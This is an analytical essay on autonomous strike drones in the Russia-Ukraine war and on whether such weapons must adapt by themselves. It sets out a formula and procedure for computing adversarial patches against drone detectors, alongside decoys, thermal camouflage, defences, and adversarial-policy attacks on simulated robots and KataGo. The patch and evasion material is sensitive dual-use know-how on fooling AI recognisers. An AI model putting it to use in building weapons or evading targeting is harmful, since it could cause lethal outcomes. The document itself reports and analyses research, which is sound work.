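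The Bumblebee is a drone from Swift Beat, a company owned by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) says the drone's software can pick out a particular target from a stored library, lock on and guide the drone to impact, with or without a pilot, including under jamming. Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said in March 2026 that they were using it.

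"Without a pilot" could mean that the drone searches for a target alone, or only that it finishes an attack alone after a person has locked it onto a target. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an earlier New York Times report, describes drones of this type as acting without human intervention "at the final stage", which is terminal guidance. The Bumblebee may be capable of more, but the public evidence doesn't include a strike in which it chose the target.

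Ukraine has gone further in Crimea. In an interview for *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026), shortly after President Zelensky dismissed him as defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukraine had attacked the Russian-occupied peninsula in tests of a drone that chooses its own targets and has no radio connection to a pilot. Nobody was mass-producing it yet. Fedorov was in a position to know, but he is enthusiastic about robotic warfare and was thinking of joining a company that makes such weapons. He did not say what the drones hit, and Meduza found no reports of deaths.

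An older Ukrainian test is harder to assess. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that ten quadcopters flew toward the front near Bakhmut in 2024 with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that two Russian soldiers died. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes the drone developer Kokhanovskyy as saying "you cannot see the video", so the death count must have come from another source, perhaps a reconnaissance drone. Kyiv has not confirmed his account. If it is accurate, this test left far more to the software than the Zaporizhzhia strike did, because people chose only a direction and a rule to attack whatever was there, not a specific site.

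### The Kargu-2 in Libya

People had argued over a similar case in Libya years before these drones appeared. Some analysts think the Kargu-2 drones used there, which flew without a data connection, chose the supply convoys and retreating fighters they attacked, but the manufacturer disputes this.

A missing data connection does not show whether a drone chose its own target. An operator may have locked the drone onto a lorry before the connection ended, or the drone may have found the lorry by itself, and an observer on the ground would see the same attack. Recovered software, as in Zaporizhzhia, or a record of the operator's commands would help. Without either, the Kargu-2 is poor evidence that drones first chose their own targets in Libya, although they may have.

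### Why remove the radio?

The Institute for the Study of War attributes Ukraine's work on machine vision to Russian electronic warfare, which kept cutting drones off from their pilots. CSIS says jamming was the practical reason for the Molniya drone's first tracker. An operator had to lock the tracker onto a target, after which it could continue without a signal. It followed contrast and movement and did not classify objects.

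But signals also fade without any help from the enemy. Beskrestnov said that the main purpose of the Molniya's tracker was to hit distant targets when radio contact disappears near the ground, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russian Molniya drones add machine vision tracking*. The curve of the earth alone can cause this. Over flat ground, the greatest distance at which two antennas can keep a direct radio path is roughly

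d = 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

with d in kilometres and the two heights in metres. If the pilot's antenna stands on a 10-metre mast and the drone is 40 kilometres away, the path breaks once the drone drops below about 43 metres. At 60 kilometres it breaks at 130 metres. A drone diving at a fuel tank therefore loses its pilot in the last seconds even if nobody is jamming it.

Jamming and signal fading are reasons to build a drone that can operate without a link, but not to remove the link altogether, since a drone that can guide itself loses little by still being able to receive a pilot's commands.

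Avoiding detection is a better explanation. Ukrainian soldiers and civilians carry detectors that pick up a drone's radio transmissions, especially its video, and warn them to take cover. A drone that transmits nothing doesn't set them off. "A UAV detector no longer saves you," Beskrestnov wrote when he announced the autonomous Molniya. Even if Ukraine had no jammers, Russia would gain from drones that don't transmit, because people would have less time to hide and interceptor crews would have less time to launch.

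Russia has also tried to make drones harder to detect while keeping the pilot. Ukrinform's *Russian forces begin using Molnia drones* reports that it moved the video signal of some piloted Molniyas to frequencies between 4.1 and 4.5 gigahertz, which most detectors receive badly or not at all. Russia has also put the Molniya on optical fibre. An army that wants to avoid detection or resist jamming therefore has several options, and only some of them take the person out of the attack.

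Avoiding detection doesn't fully explain the missing antenna either. A drone can receive radio signals without transmitting any, so engineers could have removed the video transmitter and kept a small receiver for an order to abort. If the enemy jammed it, the army would be no worse off than without a receiver. The order would be of limited use because the operator would have no video from the drone, but it could still stop an attack if, for example, commanders learned that their own troops had reached the target area. Leaving out the receiver saves a little money and weight and removes a way for the enemy to hijack the drone.

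Armies also want to protect their crews. RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield* reports that Russia's Rubicon unit hunts Ukrainian drone operators, and that Fedorov wanted to respond by letting pilots work from distant cities and adding autonomy later.

The attack on the petrol station is weak evidence that jamming of the control link pushes militaries to let software choose targets. The station does not move, so an operator could choose it from a map days in advance. The attacker needed a way to reach it when satellite navigation was unreliable, and matching terrain images would provide that. Recognising propane tanks mainly improves accuracy over the last few metres. Jamming of the link would be a much stronger reason to let software choose among moving lorries.

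### No recall, but fixed software

In most of these cases, nobody could have stopped the weapon at the end of the attack. None of them is good evidence that a weapon changed its own criteria or invented a tactic.

| Weapon | Who chose the target, and when | Could anyone stop it? | Did it adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | People chose the site before launch; software chose the object on arrival | No | Corrected its course |
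| V2U with a modem, 2025 | Reportedly software, in flight | Possibly | Corrected its course; perhaps reacted to losses in its group |
| V2U without a modem, from late 2025 | Reportedly software, in flight | No | As above |
| Spiderweb quadcopters, 2025 | Operators, on screen during the attack | Probably, until the link failed | Corrected their course |
| Bumblebee | A pilot, in the attacks that reporters describe; possibly software in others | Probably, while the link works | Corrects its course |
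| Crimea test drone, 2026 | Software, according to Fedorov | No | Unknown |
| Quadcopters near Bakhmut, 2024 | Software, if the account is true | No | Unknown |
| Kargu-2, Libya | Disputed | Not without a data link | No evidence of it |

Operators cannot recall a Molniya without a radio after launch. On a 40-kilometre flight at 100 kilometres per hour, that means 24 minutes without recall, compared with about 18 seconds under terminal guidance. In that time, a bus can arrive at the petrol station, fill up and leave, and another can arrive.

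But the people who launch the Molniya still know what it will look for. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described it to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Its route, terrain images and target list were all set before take-off. Of these weapons, the V2U comes closest to adapting, because it reportedly reacts to losses, but a few fixed rules about keeping distance and turning away from danger can produce that kind of flocking.

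Kramer also writes that no one can fully predict what a machine-learning system might do. That is true even of a network that never changes, because nobody can test it on every scene it might encounter. It might mistake a school bus in evening light for a fuel tank. But engineers can reproduce the error, because the same network should give essentially the same answer when given the same picture and settings. They can then find similar errors and retrain the network before the next launch. If the weapon had changed its own network on the way to the target, engineers would need to recover the altered version from the wreckage to reproduce the error.

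Fixed software is therefore easier to understand, both for its owners and for an enemy who gets hold of a copy. Beskrestnov says one AI-equipped Molniya carried a separate circuit to blow it up if anyone opened its top cover. Ukraine nevertheless has computers with readable code from intact drones. Ukrainian engineers can test the recognition software on as many images as they like and look for ones it gets wrong.

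## Fooling target recognition with patches, decoys and camouflage

Engineers who have a copy of a weapon's recognition software can calculate a pattern that makes the software misidentify a vehicle, rather than searching for one by trial and error. They can then print the pattern, which researchers call an adversarial patch, and stick it on the vehicle. An army can also use inflatable tanks as decoys, which don't require this calculation and can fool pilots as well as software.

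The five-step argument holds only if patches, decoys and camouflage fool target recognition and fixed defences against them fail. If better training, extra sensors or a rule for holding fire can protect a target-recognition system, deception gives an army little reason to want a weapon that adapts by itself.

### How a detector scores a vehicle

Russia's Molniya and V2U drones reportedly run a newer relative of the network YOLOv3. YOLOv3 starts with thousands of candidate boxes in each camera frame. It gives each box a label and an objectness score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the box is to contain any object. It then drops every box that scores below a threshold, often about 0.5, and merges boxes that overlap heavily.

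To hide a car that scores 0.9, a patch only has to lower the score of every box around the car below the detection threshold of 0.5. It doesn't have to make the car look like a tree. A decoy works if at least one box around the empty shell scores above that threshold.

### How to compute a patch

The attacker looks for the pattern that gives the lowest score on average over many pictures and viewing conditions:

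P* = argmin_P { E[ max_b s_b(A(x, P, t)) ] + δ·NPS(P) + γ·TV(P) }

- P is the patch, a grid of coloured pixels, and P* is the best one.
- x is a training image that contains a vehicle, and t is a random choice of angle, size and lighting. E is the average over both.
- A(x, P, t) is the image after software has transformed the patch and pasted it onto or beside the vehicle.
- b is one of the detector's boxes and s_b is its objectness score. The formula uses the highest score, because a single surviving box is enough to find the vehicle.
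- NPS, the non-printability score, rises as the patch's colours move away from those a printer can reproduce.
- TV, total variation, adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels. It is high for jagged texture, which a distant camera blurs.
- δ and γ set how much the two penalties count.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) uses essentially this formula, with δ = 0.01 and γ = 2.5.

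The computer starts with an arbitrary pattern, pastes it into a batch of images and runs the detector, which stays fixed throughout. It calculates how the total would change if each pixel of the patch became slightly redder, greener or bluer, then moves every pixel a little in the direction that lowers the total. It repeats these steps thousands of times.

A smoother patch helps the attacker up to a point. One of Woo and Lee's patches cut objectness scores by an average of 33 percent at γ = 0 and 81 percent at γ = 1, but only 47 percent at γ = 40, when the pattern was almost a single colour.

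Computing a patch against a detector requires that detector's internal numbers. Ukraine may well have these numbers for the Russian drones whose unencrypted computers it recovered. An army without a captured copy has to compute its patch against another model and hope that the patch transfers, meaning that it also works on the enemy's model.

### From stickers to aerial camouflage

Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch in 2017 with a sticker that could make a classifier report a toaster in a picture of a banana. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé presented a pattern that, printed on paper, hid people from a YOLO detector, according to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023). The survey also reports patches that cut YOLO's mean average precision from 65.70 percent to 0.02 percent. This standard accuracy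 measure reflects both missed objects and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 100 percent.

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) reviews work on aerial images, which soon gave less dramatic results. Den Hollander and colleagues computed patches to conceal vehicles from an aerial detector and found that the patches worked less well from farther away. Hartnett and colleagues tested printed patches against overhead detectors and concluded that the attack was much harder under those conditions, and that the real threat might be lower than earlier studies had suggested.

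### Digital patches and printed ones

In Woo and Lee's digital test, a computed patch on each car's roof cut the detector's mean average precision from 56 percent to 6 percent. A random pattern of the same size cut it to 20 percent, so about 36 of the 50 percentage points lost came from covering the roof with anything. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the computed pattern. Their objectness scores support this, since the computed patch lowered them by 73 percent and the random one by 29 percent, but for precision, covering the roof seems to have mattered more than the pattern.

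Simulated weather effects such as fog, rain and snow also cut the detector's precision, from 56 percent to 34 percent without any patch.

For the physical test, researchers put printed sheets of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs of three cars and filmed them from heights of roughly 40 and 60 metres. Woo and Lee credit their table of these results to Du and colleagues (2022), so the tests are probably not new. The average objectness score of a car with a roof patch was between 0.20 and 0.75 times its normal value. A car that normally scores 0.9 would then score between 0.18 and 0.67. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss the car at the low end of that range but still find it at the high end.

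In digital tests, strips on the ground around a car cut scores by 86 percent, more than a roof patch did. But roof patches worked better in physical tests on the street, where they reduced scores to between 20 and 34 percent of normal, compared with 43 and 75 percent for the printed strips. Woo and Lee think the strips depend on exact placement, whereas a roof patch moves with the car.

Shrestha and colleagues tested patches under more realistic constraints. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to find out which colours their printer could produce, and limited the patches to those. They then placed a 2-metre decal on simulated vehicles seen from 19 to 63 metres, and compared each computed patch with an ordinary decal of the same size. The computed patches made four detectors miss 3 to 7 percent of the vehicles they would otherwise have found, compared with 1 to 5 percent for the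 ordinary decals. The computed pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points to the share missed.

Much of the difficulty comes from needing one patch to work on all vehicles and from all heights. Shrestha and colleagues computed a separate printable patch for each of 24 frames, and every patch hid its vehicle from a segmentation model, which labels each pixel of an image as vehicle or background. A single printable patch, computed for all vehicles and heights, hid 42 percent of the vehicles. The 42 percent figure is the relevant one because an army has to print its patches before it knows where the drone will come from.

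They also stuck the printed decal on two die-cast model cars and photographed them at distances that corresponded to the simulated heights. In 21 pairs of photographs within that range, the decal never caused the detector to miss a car. If the decal's true success rate were 13.3 percent, the chance of 21 failures in a row would be 0.867²¹, or about 5 percent, so the true rate is probably below 13.3 percent. The test can't rule out the simulated rate of 12.1 percent, however. The 21 pairs also came from only seven camera positions, so they provide less information than 21 independent trials would.

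### Distance and angle

In simulation, how well the decal fooled the segmentation model depended heavily on the camera's height. When the camera looked almost straight down, the decal hid 69 percent of vehicles from 19 to 30 metres but only 4 percent from 50 to 63 metres, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Viewing angle also mattered. The decal hid 29 percent of vehicles when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical, and none when it was more than 60 degrees from vertical.

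This is a problem for the defender because a drone usually has to find its target from farther away, where the patch hardly works. At 100 kilometres per hour, the drone covers the last 30 metres in about a second, and a simple contrast tracker, like the Molniya's first one, could finish the attack even if the recogniser lost the vehicle. A roof decal also does little against a small drone that approaches low and from the side. These distances apply to one camera and one decal. A longer lens or a larger pattern would change them, though the vehicle's flat surfaces limit how large the pattern can be.

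### Patches against an unknown model

Shrestha and colleagues computed their patch against one segmentation model, SegFormer-B0, and one detector, RetinaNet. The results for the other models show how well the patch transfers to models it wasn't computed against. The table gives the share of vehicles that each model stopped detecting when the patch with printable colours was added. These figures are averages over three runs, before subtracting the effect of an ordinary decal.

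| Model | Task | Used to compute the patch? | Vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | Segmentation | No | 77.5% |
| CLIPSeg, told to find "a car" | Segmentation | No | 43.4% |
| FCN-R50 | Segmentation | No | 21.3% |
| SegFormer-B0 | Segmentation | Yes | 14.7% |
| SegFormer-B2 | Segmentation | No | 1.7% |
| FCOS | Detection | No | 5.6% |
| RetinaNet | Detection | Yes | 5.1% |
| YOLOv8n | Detection | No | 4.4% |
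| Faster R-CNN | Detection | No | 2.7% |

The patch worked far better on DeepLabv3 than on the model it was computed for, but it had almost no effect on SegFormer-B2, a larger version of that original model. Someone printing patches to fool an unknown recogniser might therefore succeed by chance but couldn't count on it. Drones that use a YOLO network to draw boxes around objects rely on a detector similar to those in the lower half of the table, where the patch did little.

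This also supports Feldman and colleagues' suggestion of fielding diverse models, since a patch that defeats one recogniser may leave the others almost unaffected.

All these results come from civilian vehicles and publicly known models. A military recogniser might be easier to fool, because its developers have fewer pictures of enemy vehicles to train on, or harder to fool, because they expected attacks.

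### Patches for thermal cameras

Many military drones carry thermal cameras, which record the heat that objects emit and barely register printed colours. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) points out that attackers therefore can't reproduce visible textures by sticking hot or cold materials on an object. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) is part of research that has tried small light bulbs and special clothing instead.

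The power that a surface radiates per square metre is

M = εσT⁴

where T is its temperature in kelvin, σ is a physical constant and ε, the emissivity, is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the material. An attacker can change T with heaters or coolers, but heat spreads through the material and blurs the edges of the pattern. Changing ε avoids this. If a panel at 300 kelvin (27 °C) has an emissivity of 0.95 and a coating lowers it to 0.75, the panel radiates as though it were about 17 degrees colder, ignoring any heat it reflects from its surroundings.

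*AdvDyn* (2026) proposes a patch made of material whose emissivity changes with an electric current, so that it could show a different pattern as the scene changes. Such a patch would support the argument for adaptive weapons, because retraining a recogniser on earlier patterns wouldn't necessarily help against new ones. But armies would have to fit powered panels to vehicles exposed to mud and shellfire, and whoever computes the patterns would still have to know or guess which recogniser the drone carries.

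### Inflatable tanks, mannequins and tyres

Armies in Ukraine use much simpler deception on a large scale. China supplies Russia with growing numbers of inflatable models of military equipment to attract Ukrainian drones, as Brüggmann (2026) reports in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg*. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* describes dummy weapons that Russian troops deliberately leave visible near much better hidden real equipment.

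Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reports false air-defence positions with mannequins along roads in occupied territory. The Ukrainian news agency UNN says Russia intends the mannequins to distract Ukrainian drones that use machine vision. They could equally fool a pilot watching a grainy picture.

Pilots have to deal with Ukrainian decoys too. The state newspaper Российская газета describes a Russian operator's screen with several apparent targets, only two of them real. The others are heat traps, fake radio emitters and a dummy made of plywood and canvas. The newspaper praises operators who can tell the difference, so it is unlikely to say much about those who are fooled.

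A patch exploits a quirk of a particular network, and a person looking at the same picture still recognises the vehicle. A good inflatable tank looks like a tank to people too, so its maker doesn't need a copy of the enemy's software, and the recogniser's label "tank" correctly describes the picture.

Suppose an area contains R real vehicles and D decoys, and a recogniser accepts a share a of the real ones and a share b of the decoys. The share of its choices that are real is

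aR / (aR + bD).

With 10 tanks and 30 decoys, a recogniser that accepts 90% of tanks (a = 0.9) and 60% of decoys (b = 0.6) accepts 9 tanks and 18 decoys, so only a third of the objects it accepts are tanks. If another sensor lowers b to 0.1, it accepts 9 tanks and 3 decoys, and the share rises to three quarters. Adding more decoys lowers the share again, so it matters that decoys are cheap.

In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) judges a decoy partly by whether the enemy spends more on attacking it than its owner spent on making it. Russia's Gerbera and Parodiya drones, made of foam and wood, carry a lens that gives them roughly the radar signature of an armed Shahed. They cost less than $10,000 each and reportedly made up about half of some attacks. A $500,000 missile costs 50 times as much as a $10,000 decoy. A $2,500 Sting interceptor drone costs a quarter as much as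 the decoy, so Ukraine did not need to give its weapons more autonomy to fix the cost imbalance.

In January 2025 Maurin made a fake radio call near Pokrovsk that drew Russian soldiers out of a bunker to check, revealing that they held the position. But Maurin says the effect of deception on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result." Maurin founded a company that makes decoys, so this caution goes against Maurin's commercial interest. Drone makers face the same uncertainty. In October 2026 LB.ua interviewed Maksym Savanevskyi, communications director of The Fourth Law, under a headline about whether it is realistic to deceive AI guidance. A useful trial would be to send the same drones, with and without pilots, against a mixture of real vehicles and decoys and count the hits. No such trial seems to be public.

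Militaries also change the appearance of real equipment. Camouflage nets break up a vehicle's outline, and some also weaken its heat signature. In 2023 Russia began laying car tyres on the wings of its strategic bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that this makes it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise an aeroplane. If that was the purpose, the tyres were an attack on image recognition that required no computed pattern. Other observers thought they were meant to protect the wings from small drones.

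### No documented patch in combat

No one has publicly documented a computed patch fooling a weapon in combat. DARPA says such attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that researchers usually test them under much more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield.

Armies may have tried patches without anyone reporting it. A drone that fails to recognise a lorry leaves no visible evidence that a patch worked, and an army with a working patch would keep it secret. But the physical tests suggest a simpler explanation for the lack of reports, which is that patches are unreliable and decoys are easier to make. A unit with a day to protect its vehicles would probably do better with camouflage nets and a few decoys than with printed patches.

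### Training against attacks

In adversarial training, engineers attack their own recogniser, add the resulting pictures to its training data with the correct labels, and repeat. In symbols, they look for

min_w E[ max_P L(w, x, P) ]

where w stands for the network's internal numbers, P is an attack on image x, and L is the network's error. The inner step finds the worst attack, and the outer step adjusts the network to withstand it.

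This makes a network less accurate on ordinary pictures. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry and colleagues (2018) trained a network this way on a standard set of small photographs. It was 87 percent accurate on ordinary pictures, compared with 95 percent for a normally trained network, and even with this training its accuracy fell to 46 percent under a strong attack. They tested faint changes spread across the whole picture, not patches, so the results illustrate the trade-off but don't predict how a drone would perform.

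Training a system to handle patches and decoys happens before launch. Woo and Lee recommend training on patches in realistic places, both on vehicles and beside them. Engineers can also train on decoys by photographing captured ones and labelling them as decoys. Maurin expects a system trained on confirmed examples to recognise a known fake, so a decoy might work best the first few times it is used.

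### Defences with a guarantee

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no patch up to a certain size can change the answer. *PatchCleanser*, by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), describes such a defence for image classifiers. The software slides a blank mask across the image and classifies every masked copy. The mask is large enough that at least one copy completely hides any patch within the size limit, so the patch cannot affect how that copy is classified. If the copies get different answers, the software adds a further mask to decide which answer to trust.

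The proof applies to each picture separately. If the classifier correctly labels a clean picture with two masks in every possible combination of positions, no single patch within the size limit can make the method fail on that picture. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the method correctly labelled 83.9 percent of clean pictures. It guaranteed the correct label for 62.1 percent of pictures against one square patch covering 2 percent of the image.

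An enemy doesn't have to stay within these limits. The sheets in the physical tests covered 1 square metre, which is almost 7 percent of a 15-square-metre view around a car. Several patches, a pattern over the whole vehicle or an inflatable tank would also fall outside the guarantee. If a vehicle is only a few pixels long, a mask large enough to cover the patch may also hide the vehicle.

The method also takes a lot of computing. With 36 mask positions, a computer that normally processes 30 frames per second would process less than one, even without a second mask.

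Other defences are designed to find the patch and erase it. According to Woo and Lee, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that locating a patch accurately doesn't reliably restore the detector's performance. Shrestha and colleagues didn't test any defences, but they suspect that patches with printable colours and little fine detail may be harder to locate than those researchers usually test.

### Combining sensors

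A second sensor helps most when the enemy has to fool it in a different way. A thermal camera can show that an inflatable tank has no warm engine, and a printed patch has little effect on radar. The benefit also depends on how the weapon combines the sensors. Suppose the enemy can fool each sensor 30 percent of the time, whether to pass off a decoy as real or to hide a real vehicle, and that fooling one sensor makes it no easier to fool another.

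| Rule for accepting a target | Decoys accepted | Real vehicles hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 30% | 30% |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 9% | 51% |
| Two sensors, either is enough | 51% | 9% |
| Three sensors, at least two must agree | 22% | 22% |

With two sensors, an army has to choose between reducing mistaken attacks on civilians and reducing missed targets. Requiring both sensors to agree before an attack protects civilians better, but it also makes tanks easier to hide, because the enemy only has to fool one sensor. A third sensor reduces both kinds of error but adds cost and weight, which matters for a drone that flies only once.

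The table is optimistic because enemies try to fool several sensors at once. In Российская газета's account, the heat traps and false emitters were meant to help dummies fool other sensors as well as cameras.

### Holding fire and looking again

An army can also set a weapon to attack only when its recogniser's confidence is above a high threshold. In the example with 10 tanks and 30 decoys, suppose that raising the threshold lowers the share of accepted tanks from 90 to 70 percent and the share of accepted decoys from 60 to 20 percent. The weapon then accepts 7 tanks and 6 decoys instead of 9 tanks and 18 decoys. The army gives up two possible hits to avoid twelve mistakes, which is worthwhile if drones are scarce or a mistake could kill civilians.

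Programming a drone not to attack when its recogniser is unsure doesn't help against a patch that hides a vehicle, because the enemy's aim is to prevent the attack. It also fails when the recogniser gives a wrong identification with high confidence, as it may with a realistic inflatable decoy.

A drone that is unsure of a target could look again instead of attacking or giving up. In three examples where Shrestha and colleagues show a detector losing a vehicle, the vehicle's score fell from 0.57–0.90 to 0.42–0.49, just below the threshold. Engineers could program the drone to look again from a different side whenever a score falls between 0.4 and 0.5. Since the roof decal stopped working at shallow angles, a second look might well expose the vehicle. This would use more battery power and produce more false alarms to check, and an enemy could respond by putting patches on the sides too. But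 engineers could write and test the rule before the flight.

### GARD and SABER

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme, announced in 2019, funded research into defences meant to work against broad classes of attack instead of one known trick. It also produced Armory, an open-source platform for testing attacks and defences under the same conditions. Such testing matters because a defence often looks effective until somebody designs an attack specifically against it.

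A newer DARPA programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), aims to build a team that attacks military AI as an enemy would. Its call for proposals covers both ground and air systems. According to DARPA, programme manager Nathaniel Bastian said in 2025 that there was no well-developed way to assess AI-enabled systems already on the battlefield for such weaknesses. He also wants to know how an enemy might combine several attacks to cause real harm, which a test of one patch on one detector can't show.

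Without such tests, an army may not know how often an enemy could fool its deployed recognisers, and the break-even rule with deception depends on that rate. A commander who has to guess it could rely too much on software that a plywood dummy can fool, or demand a far more complicated weapon when a heat sensor and a few hundred new training pictures would have been enough.

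## Whether the weapon itself has to adapt

According to step 3 of the argument, the weapon has to adapt by itself, because an enemy who keeps inventing tricks will stay ahead of people who update the weapon's software between missions. Whether that is true depends on how fast each side responds and whether a weapon that changed itself would respond any better.

### Three places where adaptation can happen

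| Where | What changes | Who makes the change | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the weapon, during a mission | Route, choice of sensor, possibly the recogniser itself | Software | Milliseconds to hours |
| Across the fleet | Recognition models, flight software, radio settings | Engineers | Days to weeks |
| In the organisation | Tactics, training, purchases, production | Commanders, officials and firms | A day for a tactic, weeks or months for new hardware |

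Only adaptation during a mission could require adaptive agency, and even there a weapon may just follow a rule that engineers wrote in advance.

Officials don't always make clear which kind of adaptation they mean. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command and said that Ukraine's lesson was "the need for a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt". The "system" is an organisation, which the Pentagon hopes to establish by October 2027, though out of context the phrase could describe a drone. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth went on to talk about joining procurement to operations, so that troops, engineers and entrepreneurs could learn and revise their equipment quickly. Hegseth plainly wants more autonomous weapons too, but this remark is no reason to make them rewrite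 themselves.

### Countermeasure cycles in Ukraine

CEPA reports that Samuel Bendett, an expert on Russian drones, put the cycle of new drones and new defences at two weeks to three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko thought it usually took a few months and sometimes a few weeks. Phachulia (2026) writes in *Innovation Under Fire* that the war has compressed development that normally takes years into weeks or even days.

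Russia's long-range attack drones have been through a full cycle of countermeasures. *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (Vivdych, 2026) describes how Ukraine learned to shoot them down with cheap interceptor drones and Russia responded with faster, jet-powered ones. Early in the summer of 2026, nearly half of the jet-powered drones got through. A few months later Ukraine was intercepting 77.4 percent, according to *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026), so the share getting through had roughly halved. The new engine made the drones faster without making them more autonomous, but the added speed leaves defenders less time to react and so gives them a reason to automate interception.

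The Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed drone, has changed in a similar way. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes how Russia improvises modifications, tests them in combat, and then standardises or discards them, in weeks rather than years. Mukhina (2026), in *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front*, reports that in September 2026 the Ukrainian adviser Serhii Beskrestnov expected Gerans to start carrying 20-element satellite-navigation antennas to resist jamming.

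Some of the quickest adaptations involve no engineering. A commander can order a convoy to wait for dark on the same day that a new drone appears. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* notes that Ukrainian troops hang nets over supply roads and increasingly move at night, in bad weather or under trees, where Russian drones are least able to spot them.

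Recognition software needs data as well as programmers. More than 100 companies train models on combat data in the Brave1 Dataroom, part of a state technology programme, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. Ukrinform's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies training AI models using Brave1 Dataroom data* reports that a related platform, Avengers Labs, offers millions of labelled frames from real drone missions. Ukraine began opening its battlefield data to allies in March 2026, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models* (2026).

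Battlefield pictures are easier to collect than to prepare for training. AI developers and drone makers told Euromaidan Press in *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* that the data varies a lot in quality, and that labelling and cleaning it is among the slowest and most expensive parts of the work. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a blurred shape was a howitzer or a plywood copy. This preparation is the main practical obstacle to overnight retraining. A drone that learned in flight would avoid the delay only by learning from unlabelled pictures.

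### What a slow update costs

A simple model shows when this delay matters. Suppose the enemy introduces a new trick every T days, and the fleet needs L days to counter it. While a trick works, the hit rate falls from h to h − Δ. If L is no longer than T, the average hit rate is

h − Δ·(L/T).

The table uses invented values, with 45 hits per hundred drones normally and 15 while a trick works.

| New trick every | Update takes 2 days | Update takes 7 days | Update takes 14 days |
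|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 40.7 | 30 | 15 |
| 30 days | 43 | 38 | 31 |
| 90 days | 44.3 | 42.7 | 40.3 |

Onboard adaptation could add at most the difference between these figures and 45. If tricks arrive every three months and an update takes a week, a weapon that adapted perfectly and instantly would gain 2.3 hits per hundred. At the fast end of Bendett's range, with updates that take two weeks, it would gain 30. An army in that position has good reason to want adaptive weapons, but it would gain 25.7 of those 30 hits by cutting its update time to two days, and engineers could test the new software before anyone flew it.

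Averages are less helpful if the enemy saves a trick for one important day. If a force sends 500 drones against an invasion fleet and the trick defeats them, retraining the following week won't help if the invasion has already succeeded. This possibility is a better argument for onboard adaptation than the ordinary pace of the war in Ukraine, where forces nearly always get another chance. It also strengthens the case for fielding diverse recognisers.

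The calculation applies only to countermeasures that people devise. If the enemy used decoys or jammers that changed automatically within seconds, engineers could not keep up, and the weapon would need at least a prepared set of responses to choose from.

### Simulated robots and the opponent that lies down

An adaptive weapon would be more useful if capable agents that train against enemies eventually had no weaknesses left. Researchers have tested this in games with *adversarial policies*, which are strategies an attacker trains only to make one particular opponent fail.

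In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated humanoid robots that had learned by playing against earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47 percent of games. The researchers then trained a new blocker for only 20 million steps against a copy of the runner that could no longer learn. The new blocker never stood up, but it won 86 percent of games by lying contorted on the ground, which made the runner fall over without being touched. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 percent of games.

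Retraining the runner against this blocker cut the blocker's win rate to about 10 percent. A runner that trained only against the strange blocker could no longer play well against a normal one, but a runner that trained against both kept most of its skill. Gleave and colleagues then trained new blockers against each retrained runner, and these won at least as often as the original had. Retraining had removed a weakness that the original blocker exploited without contact, but the new blockers won by lying down where the runner would trip over them.

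### Superhuman Go programs

The runner was a fairly clumsy robot, so its failures might have reflected a lack of skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Go is a favourable case for the defender because the attacker can only place stones or pass, and the program plays far better than any human.

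Their first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo chose its moves without searching ahead. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule against early passing and trained another attacker, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. This attacker won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72 percent even when KataGo did 10 million search steps per move. Amateurs can beat the first attacker, and human experts can learn the second attacker's ring trick and use it against Go programs.

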